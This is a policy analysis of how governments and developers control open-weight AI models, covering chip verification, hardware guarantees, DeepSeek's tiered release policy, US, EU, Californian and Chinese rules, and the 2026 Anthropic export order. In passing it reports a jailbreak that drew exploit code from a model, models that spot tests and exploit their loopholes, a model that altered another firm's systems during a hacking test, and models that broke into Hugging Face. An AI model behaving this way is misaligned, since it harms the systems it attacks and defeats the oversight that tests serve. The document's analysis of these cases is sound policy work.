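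The time a chip takes to answer a server limits how far away it can be, because nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a trusted server in Frankfurt within four milliseconds, the signal took at most two milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 600 kilometres from Frankfurt. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot speed it up. The method depends on a secret key that never leaves the chip, since otherwise another device could answer in its place.

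The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says that Nvidia's own representatives said in private technical talks, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Even if the method works, it shows only where a chip is, so a chip in a Malaysian data centre passes the test no matter who rents it.

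More ambitious designs would check what the chip does. Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, would add a second processor to each AI chip and seal both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor would monitor the chip and enforce agreed rules. It could also combine its records with those of other chips to prove a statement such as "this model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train" without revealing the model or its data. The rules could be updated, and changes might need the joint approval of several governments.

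Full FlexHEG chips do not exist yet. Secure areas in today's processors can already run a program and prove that nobody has altered it, but most of them are in CPUs rather than GPUs. In tests that Gomes cites, GPUs ran DeepSeek models about 12 times as fast as CPUs on average, so for now these secure areas suit only small models.

### Are hardware controls better than limits on models?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that governments should put such controls in hardware instead of restricting access to open-weight models. The argument runs as follows:

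1. Anyone can copy weights, so no single country can contain them.
2. Restrictions push people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and private machines, where nobody can monitor them.
3. Poorer countries lose most. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer GPUs, so small open-weight models are often the only AI a country can run for itself.
4. Chips are physical and come from few factories, so rules in the hardware can hold wherever the weights go.

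Gomes proposes starting with three rules for new data-centre chips. Training runs above a set size would generate a signed record. The most capable models would run only on verified machines, which would prevent unauthorised copies. Chips would have to check in periodically or lose some performance. Machines without an internet connection could use licences that expire unless someone renews them.

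The first and fourth steps are sound, but the evidence for the second is thinner. Gomes cites chip smuggling, the popularity of programs for running models at home, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned public AI services. Smuggling is a response to limits on chips, the kind of control Gomes favours, and the survey concerned employers' bans, so neither shows what happens when a government restricts the publication of weights. Gomes accepts that such restrictions can reduce real risks where a model has extreme capabilities.

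The rule about verified machines is also hard to reconcile with open-weight release. If a model runs only where an authority permits it, people who download the weights lose the independence that makes open-weight models valuable to a hospital or a small country. Exempting published weights would preserve that independence but do nothing about their misuse.

Another difficulty is that millions of existing chips have no such controls and will work for years. Gomes compares the transition to the end of leaded petrol, when governments regulated new supply and waited for the old stock to disappear. Unlike the old petrol, however, the stock of uncontrolled chips could become more dangerous even as it shrinks, because the same chips can run more capable models as models become more efficient.

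Governments could abuse the controls too, because a mechanism that can slow a terrorist's chips can also slow those of a journalist, a rival company or another country. Even allies may hesitate to buy chips that Washington could switch off. Gomes therefore wants several parties to sign any order to restrict chips, and also calls for public logs, independent audits and laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

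Hardware controls could make large training runs much easier to verify, which would help enforce both thresholds and any future international agreement. But rules for new data-centre chips would miss small open-weight models that people modify and run on their own machines. Gomes finds existing law weakest for these models, which the AI Act's strictest duties also miss.

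## Control before release: testing and the decision to publish

Once people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot withdraw it, and chip controls cannot remove it. The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which a developer or regulator has full control of an open-weight model. Until then, the developer can retrain the model, offer it only as a hosted service or cancel it.

The developer of a closed model can keep revising its decision to release it, as Anthropic did when it switched off two models in June 2026. It can also repair faults that testing missed, whereas testing has to catch the faults in an open-weight model before release.

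Some open-weight developers gain a little time to reconsider by launching a hosted service before they release the weights. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3, and UK AISI and CAISI published the results of their joint tests of the model's hacking ability while the company could still have changed its plans.

### What tests must cover before publication

A closed developer can test the product its customers will use, with the filters on. A developer that plans to publish weights also has to consider how others could modify the model. Tse and colleagues therefore call for evaluators to simulate tampering by altering the model as an attacker might, which OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. Fine-tuning is the best-known method, but an attacker can also remove parts of the network, merge the model with another one or steer its internal activity while it runs. Outside auditors need the weights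 to test these methods.

Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any important change, for example to the training data, the tools the model can use or the method of release. A developer that tested a model as a hosted service should therefore test it again before publishing the weights.

Even thorough tests are incomplete. Frontier models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, and some exploit loopholes in the tests. Other people may also build better tools around a published model, which can make it more capable than it was when the developer decided to release it.

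### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it decides which models to release. The company restated its commitment to open weights but explained for the first time when it would withhold them. Cheng (2026) describes the policy in detail for the Chinese technology news site Zhidx.

DeepSeek decides separately on its two channels, which are hosted access and downloadable weights. Approval for its website and API does not carry over to the weights. For each channel, the company assesses four areas of risk:

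- **Cyberattacks:** whether the model could carry out large-scale attacks.
- **Chemical and biological risks:** whether it makes such weapons easier to design, obtain or use.
- **Harmful manipulation:** whether it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or a few very influential ones.
- **Loss of control:** whether it could depart from its intended goals and escape human control.

In each area, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. The second question matters because a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to, as Liu (2026) explains in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. DeepSeek runs the tests without its filters before publishing weights.

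#### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each model with the strongest open-weight model available and with a set of leading closed models. It assigns a tier in each risk area:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish it after the usual assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones. DeepSeek compares the risk with its "red lines", which mark unacceptable outcomes. It must also apply safeguards, preferably ones that still work after publication, test the model without filters, consider releasing it in phases and get approval from its ethics committee.
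- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company records that margin internally.

Suppose evaluators score models from 0 to 100 in each area, and that in all four areas the strongest open-weight model scores 50 and the best closed model scores 80. Three imagined models would then fall into different tiers:

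| Imagined model | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological | Manipulation | Loss of control | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small general model for laptops | 30 | 25 | 35 | 20 | L1 |
| Large programming model | 65 | 45 | 40 | 48 | L2, for cyberattacks |
| Specialist biology model | 20 | 82 | 15 | 10 | L3, for chemical and biological risks |

The biology model scores an average of only 32, far below the strongest open-weight model's score, but it faces the strictest conditions because of one result. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that the company does not use an overall ranking. DeepSeek could still offer the biology model as a hosted service if the model passed the separate assessment for hosting.

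In practice, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical cut-offs. Under this scheme, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have been rated L2 for cyberattacks at release, since it led the open-weight models but trailed OpenAI's best.

#### How firm the limits are

The L1 tier has the weakness of any test based on marginal risk, because its baseline changes when rivals release new models. If a rival published a model that scored 70 for cyberattacks, the programming model would drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. DeepSeek does record how much each release adds to cumulative risk, and the red lines give L2 and L3 models a limit that does not depend on rivals. DeepSeek took the red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

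Testing without filters still leaves the model's refusal training in place, so DeepSeek would also need to simulate tampering to estimate the worst case.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven internal members, including managers and staff from the safety, legal and product teams, and can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that the people who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Each model card must list the risks DeepSeek assessed and its reasons for publishing.

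But DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model, so outsiders could not check the most important decision. Liu doubts that companies will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

#### The document's removal

On 4 December, the Chinese news site Guancha (2026) noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and relied on copies users had saved. No later report explains the removal or says the document has returned. On 5 December, ChinaTechNews still described the policy as current and did not mention the removal. DeepSeek may be correcting the text or may have dropped it. Until the company explains, the policy is evidence of what DeepSeek was prepared to announce, but it would be unwise to count on it as a commitment.

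### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 applies to any developer of open-weight models near the frontier. Concordia AI had already written a general framework for frontier models with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many of its procedures assume that the developer can restrict access, monitor use and withdraw a release. The new framework goes through six stages of risk management and replaces the parts that depend on this control:

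| Stage | What ordinary practice assumes | Change for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | The developer can see how people use the model | Add the risks of tampering, unseen misuse and flaws that spread to many products |
| Setting thresholds | Filters and restricted access absorb some of the risk | Set lower limits on dangerous abilities |
| Analysing risks | There is one system to test and then monitor | Test the versions others could make; afterwards, look for indirect signs such as abuse of the developer's own API |
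| Deciding on release | A moderately risky model can go out under restrictions | Choose between hosting, vetted access and publication before the weights are out |
| Reducing risks | The developer can check identities and filter requests | Filter training data, and rely on model hubs and hosts for checks on users |
| Governance | The developer's own committees are in charge | Hosts and companies that adapt the model need their own procedures |

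Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, while DeepSeek includes it. Both choices are defensible, since DeepSeek is assessing everything its models might do and Tse and colleagues are concerned with the risk that openness adds.

#### Four dimensions for a margin of safety

A developer needs a wider margin of safety for an open-weight model because it cannot step in later. Tse and colleagues use four dimensions to set that margin:

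- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, what they connect it to and who oversees it. For an open-weight model, this could be a hospital with strict rules or a private computer with none.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm. Potential misusers range from ordinary users with ready-made tools to skilled developers with one machine, professional teams and groups with resources like those of an AI company.
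- **Enabling capability:** what the best-equipped of these people could get out of the model after changing it. The most important abilities are the ones an attacker would otherwise lack.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through quick software updates or checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb.

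Releasing a model that can turn newly announced software flaws into working attacks might be acceptable if most organisations installed updates within days, but releasing the same model might be unacceptable if hospitals took six months to install them.

The framework gives no scale for any dimension and no formula for combining them. Tse and colleagues call for an overall judgement, so two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Resilience is especially hard to apply because it differs between countries, and a developer cannot publish weights only for the well-defended ones. A cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared places that an attacker could reach.

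The framework's example of a staged release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. The company first let vetted security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then widened access and opened the API, and finally published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI is citing its own conduct, but this sequence gives defenders time and lets a developer stop the release if partners find a serious problem.

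### What the law requires of each kind

Most official rules apply to both kinds of model, but the US federal review reportedly covers only closed ones:

| Authority | Closed frontier model | Open-weight frontier model | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Documentation, risk assessment, testing and incident reports | The same | Binding |
| US federal government | Review in the 30 days before release | Reportedly excluded | Voluntary |
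| California | Published safety framework and a report on each new model, if the developer is large enough | The same | Binding |
| China | Security assessment and registration for many public services | The same for hosted versions; the state can also stop publication | Binding for services |

#### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the companies are based. They do not need a regulator's permission to release a model, but all of them must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

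Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. A developer can fail to qualify, or lose the exemption, in three ways:

- **The licence is too restrictive.** European Commission guidelines give examples such as bans on commercial use and special terms for products with many users. Kimi K3's licence, which requires some businesses to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, probably fails. The MIT licence that DeepSeek mainly uses has no such terms.
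- **The developer charges for the model.** The guidelines treat a model as outside the exemption if people must pay for access to it.
- **The model poses systemic risk.** The Act presumes this above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute.

A developer whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. The exemption for open-weight models therefore mainly spares developers of smaller models some paperwork and does little for developers of frontier models.

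The same duties affect open-weight and closed models differently. The publisher of an open-weight model has to rely on outsiders to report incidents, and protecting the weights from theft no longer serves a purpose once anyone can download them.

#### US federal review

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to submit frontier models for government review before release (Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*). The order gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well models can hack, and a voluntary framework for companies to find out whether their model counts as a "covered frontier model" (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

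The White House showed the framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on several people briefed at the meetings, a covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. It also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. During the review, companies would keep the model in a secure environment, limit employees' access and log its use in detail.

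Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the government wants to test models as close to launch as possible. Testing a near-final model gives more relevant results but leaves less time to fix the problems testers find. The shorter time is tolerable for a closed model because its developer can still fix it after launch.

The exclusion of open-weight models may not last. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the review to these models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Because the text is secret, outsiders cannot check what it now covers.

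The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is voluntary too. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. No Chinese developer is on the list. Several of the listed companies publish open-weight models, so auditors could examine how they decide whether to release them.

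#### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessment. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027.

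California's law has no open-source exemption, but its training-compute threshold is ten times the EU's. Kimi K3 would have to be trained on about 160 trillion tokens to reach it. The leading open-weight models may therefore fall below the threshold, and a start-up whose model exceeds it can avoid the heaviest duties if its revenue is low enough.

#### Chinese rules and priorities

China's main rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China. Before launching a chatbot that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Official guidance on open-weight models is softer. Tse and colleagues cite a framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, which calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses and tell users about the risks.

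Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance development and security, to which Chinese law gives equal weight. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping said that countries should "encourage open source and openness", but he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Some observers concluded from the first remark that China had chosen openness whatever the risks, but Webster disagrees.

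The benefits of openness for China include foreign users, investment in its start-ups and competition for expensive American models. Webster considers several risks that might nevertheless lead Beijing to restrict publication:

- **Political dissent** is an unlikely reason. China already checks identities and monitors speech online, and the strongest models need expensive hardware.
- **Cyberattacks on China** are a more plausible one. Webster noted in August that Chinese models were well behind the best American ones at hacking, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5 in UK tests.
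- **Biological or chemical weapons** could alarm officials if someone demonstrated that a model helped to make one. They might then require developers to filter training data instead of banning publication.

The Chinese government may also be waiting because new dangers are likely to appear first in American models. If Chinese models are several months behind, officials have that long to stop a release or require changes to it.

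Companies can also restrict access for commercial reasons. Alibaba offered its strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through an API, which Webster attributes mainly to its cloud business. It later published the weights of its top Qwen 3.8 model. According to Guancha, Alibaba and Tencent have recently said they will reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models to make publishing the weights safer.

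### Should both kinds face the same mandatory tests?

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the US should review both open-weight and closed models, and that Congress should eventually make the reviews mandatory. One of MacCarthy's examples is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's internal systems during a hacking test after an outside tester mistakenly gave it internet access. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported US rules, publishing the weights would exempt that version from review, even though it would not make such behaviour less likely.

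Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the exclusion also becomes harder to defend as open-weight models approach closed ones in hacking ability. UK AISI's December results for Kimi K3.1 Pro have strengthened that argument since August.

#### The objection that safeguards are removable

Critics reply that testing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked.

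MacCarthy responds that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is only partly convincing, because a host can close the account of someone who misuses a fine-tuned model, and distillation produces a new model without changing the original. A better response is that testers can measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

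That response also weakens the case for identical tests. A model that is safe only with its filters on may be fit for hosted access but not for publication. A reasonable rule would require tests for open-weight and closed models at the same level of capability, but the tests of open-weight models would be run without filters and after tampering. The rule would also set a stricter limit for open-weight models, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

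#### The burden on smaller developers

Another objection is that reviews would favour large companies. Many businesses and researchers depend on open-weight models, and a small developer may lack the secure facilities that the US review involves. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion of open models partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. Fortune reports a view that the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

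Tse and colleagues would reduce the burden of testing by matching the tests to the model. A model far below the closed frontier would need only a simple evaluation, while one that surpassed it would need the most intensive tests and an outside audit. The choice of tests should depend on dangerous ability rather than parameter count, because a small specialist model that is cheap to train and easy to run on a laptop may need more scrutiny before release than a larger but less capable one.

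#### Who would bind foreign developers

Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, and a US law that bound only American developers would delay American releases while Chinese releases continued. MacCarthy therefore proposes requiring all models, foreign and domestic, to comply with US safety rules to enter the American market. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies in a similar way.

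Market access matters to a company such as Moonshot, which sells API access and seeks agreements with businesses that host its models, but much less to a developer that gives its weights away and has no customers or staff in the country. A government can still act against American hubs and hosts that distribute an untested model, but by then the weights may already be public elsewhere.

MacCarthy also calls for cooperation with China, arguing that both countries want to prevent cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Chinese government has the most direct power over Chinese releases because it can stop a company from publishing a model, by legal or informal means. Webster infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Chinese officials did not consider any of those models an unacceptable risk.

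## Control after release: recall, hosts and bans

Two events in the summer of 2026 show how much a government's power over a model depends on who holds the weights. In June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and two closed models went offline around the world. In late July, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, after which no order to Moonshot or anyone else could have withdrawn the model.

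### The order of 12 June

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

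The government was reacting to a jailbreak. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the flaws it had seen were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work.

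The models came back in stages:

- **26 June:** Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), all of these partners were American. Fable 5 stayed offline.
- **30 June:** The Commerce Department lifted the order for both models.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned to the public, 19 days after the letter.

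By then Anthropic had added a safeguard against the method Amazon found. It had also agreed to report malicious activity to the government and work with it on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

### A strong but blunt control

The order took full effect within a day because Anthropic's customers had never held the weights, and whoever controls access to a hosted model can end it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that a hosted model's weights normally stay in the US and only access to them crosses the border.

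This power also gave the government leverage, and it obtained a technical change and several promises from Anthropic. At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 that month and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners.

But an order aimed at foreigners also cut off every American user, and it did nothing about other companies' models. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the quick reversal showed how hard it is to sustain such a restriction while comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. Within days of the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and, Lawfare reports, advertised it as a model any business could download across any border. But GLM-5.2 was clearly weaker than Fable 5, and Anthropic had fixed the fault that prompted the order, so competition explains at most part of the reversal.

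### What the order cost

#### A weak legal basis

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department demand a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The order went beyond earlier practice in three ways:

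- The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power.
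- The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, while the order covered every foreigner in the world.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department soon lifted it, so the courts may never settle these questions.

The procedure was also unusual. The department regularly sends companies private "is-informed" letters, which tell them that they need a licence for certain sales. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that these letters normally concern specific buyers, such as a Chinese company ordering chips. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that the US has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for using it. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block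 unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

#### Harm to customers and allies

Users of Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, lost access without notice. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos, which defenders use to find flaws in their own systems. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered access in early June and that the EU lost it days later. The order also shut out foreign safety institutes, including UK AISI, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

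Users abroad remain uncertain whether they can rely on hosted American models. A German hospital that builds its software on one now knows that one official in Washington can cut off its access and has reserved the right to do so again.

### Why no order could withdraw Kimi K3

Kimi K3 differed from Fable 5 in two ways, because its developer was Chinese and its weights were public. Each limits American control separately:

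| | Developer keeps the weights | Developer has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **American developer** | One order can switch the model off everywhere | An order can stop the developer's own service and its next release, but existing copies still work |
| **Chinese developer** | Washington can cut off American customers, but only Beijing can order a shutdown | Washington can act against hubs, hosts and users within its reach, but nobody can recall the copies |

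US export rules have not restricted published weights either. Gomes notes that the January 2025 "AI diffusion" rule had a broad exclusion for them. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed that rule.

### What can still act on published weights

Governments and companies can still influence who uses a published model, although each measure leaves a way around it:

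| Measure | Whom it reaches | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from model hubs | People who look for models on the main sites | They use other sites, file sharing or an existing copy |
| Rules for cloud hosts | Customers of hosted versions | They use a foreign host, or rent a server and run the model without telling its owner |
| Licence terms | Businesses that the developer can identify and sue | They ignore the terms or choose a model with a freer licence |
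| Procurement rules | Government agencies and their contractors | They use a modified model with a new name |
| Sanctions on the developer | Americans who pay or work with the developer | They get the free weights from someone else |
| Liability of users | People whom police or claimants can identify | They hide their identity or act from another country |

File size is a small obstacle to copying a model. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits a second could download in about 35 hours. Gemma 4 12B, stored at 16 bits per parameter, would take about half an hour. Running the model is harder. If American hosts stopped offering Kimi K3, most casual users would lose access to it, because few of them can set up a data-centre server. Withdrawing Gemma from those hosts would have little effect, because it runs on a laptop.

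Hosts can also check customers' identities and filter their requests, which is more useful than refusing a model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms that provide access to models are often the best placed to act. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export Control the Future* likewise emphasises cloud services, identity systems and monitoring.

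**Licences.** Moonshot requires a separate agreement from some businesses that resell access to Kimi K3, and it could make filters a condition of that agreement. This would give it no leverage over criminals. Z.ai cannot impose even this condition on resellers of GLM-5.2, because it released the model under the permissive MIT licence.

**Procurement.** The US government has already used its purchasing power against a closed developer. When the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it barred contractors from using Claude in military work. The government could exclude Chinese open-weight models in the same way, which would protect its systems from hidden faults in those models. Contractors would have to trace what their models were built on. Rio de Janeiro's city government, for example, published a model in June that it had built on Alibaba's Qwen.

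Officials have threatened Chinese developers with Treasury sanctions and with placement on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of restricted foreign organisations. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, sanctions could restrict Americans' transactions with a developer, while an Entity List designation would mainly restrict what others may export to it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports the broader view that listing would have effectively stopped US companies from using the developers' models without a licence. Either measure could hurt a developer's business and discourage American companies from using its models, but neither would disable existing copies.

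The executive order of 2 June told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled computer crimes under existing law. These prosecutions can target users of any model, but only after the harm has occurred. Companies that build on a model distilled without permission might also inherit an intellectual property dispute, according to ComplexDiscovery.

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* suggests a sensible way to divide these duties, in which each rule falls on whoever controls the decision in question. A host would answer for its service and a user for what they do with a model. The arrangement is weakest where the host and the user are the same person.

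### Which export controls still work

The events of 2026 suggest that export controls still work where there is a chokepoint, to use Khawam's term. A licence requirement worked on Fable 5 because Anthropic controlled users' access to the model. Chip controls can slow the training of the next model. An export rule for weights that are already public has no comparable chokepoint, because people can download them without dealing with an exporter.

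An earlier Just Security article reached a similar conclusion about open-source models. It predicted that controls on particular recipients would be porous and recommended choosing how to release each model according to its risks. That choice has to be made before the model is published.

### The dispute of July 2026

The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List in 2025, before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. After the announcement on 16 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to theft. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 and alleged that it had used export-restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded". Some officials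 were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

Nearly 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, wrote to President Trump on 22 July to oppose such a ban. They said it would raise their costs and entrench a few American suppliers.

#### The industry letter

Two days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". It had 25 signatories at first, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, and by 28 July the letter had 77 signatories.

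The letter asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and use targeted measures against unlawful distillation. It argued that open weights strengthen competition and give defenders the tools that attackers already have, and that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. OpenAI had provided an example of such a failure the same week, when it disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face.

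Many signatories stood to gain from the policy they recommended. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run downloaded models, and Meta and Mistral publish weights. But the support of OpenAI and Google, whose main products compete with open-weight models, is harder to explain by self-interest alone.

Amazon and Anthropic did not sign, although Amazon later published Ergo. Anthropic's absence led critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, to accuse it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

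#### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in a statement for Anthropic, writing that the company had never advocated a ban. He agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that openness necessarily helps safety and defence. He also argued that a ban would not address the two dangers that worry him most.

One danger is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful models than the US has and uses them for military superiority or repression. It could train these models in secret, so rules about published weights would not affect them. The other danger is that people use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent this, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

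Amodei proposed three alternatives:

- **Chip controls.** The US should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling. Besides limiting the Chinese government, this would hamper the training of models that US law cannot reach.
- **Action against distillation.** The government should deter large-scale harvesting of American models' outputs, whether or not the company responsible publishes weights.
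- **Mandatory testing.** Developers would have to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Amodei thinks that this would need to be global and that China might agree to it, since it too has reason to fear AI-assisted biological weapons.

All three of Amodei's alternatives would act before a model's release, when control is strongest. The first two would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company still has a commercial interest in what he proposes. The third, testing, leaves open what should happen to a model that fails. MacCarthy argues that mandatory reviews are ineffective unless the government can ban such a model. If that is right, testing would still depend on bans, though these would be based on test results rather than on openness or nationality.

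In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restricting access could favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

#### What Washington had done by December

By early December, the US government had not announced a ban on Chinese open-weight models or sanctions on their developers over distillation. In August it had reportedly left open-weight models out of its voluntary review. In late September, Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, still treated government policy on these models as an open question and urged the US to develop safer ones of its own.

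The most important new restriction, a rule on chips abroad, took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule does not stop an American company from downloading Kimi K3.

### Would a ban work?

"Ban" can mean a rule against using Chinese models, a rule against publishing American ones, or a rule against distributing any model that has failed a safety test. Each version rests on roughly the same argument:

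1. Some open-weight models are too dangerous for anyone to distribute.
2. A ban would keep them from people who would misuse them.
3. The harm prevented would outweigh the loss to lawful users.
4. The government has the legal power to impose the ban.

**The danger** varies from model to model. A ban on all open-weight models would cover thousands of small ones that add little to what criminals can already do, and a ban on Chinese ones would select by nationality, which is a poor proxy for capability. The case for banning the strongest open-weight models is better than it was in July. In June, a US government order treated foreign access to Mythos 5 as a national security risk. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 on UK AISI's simulated networks. Either the June order overstated the danger, or a model that poses the same danger is now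 publicly available and no similar order can restrict access to it. The evidence of danger in biology is thinner.

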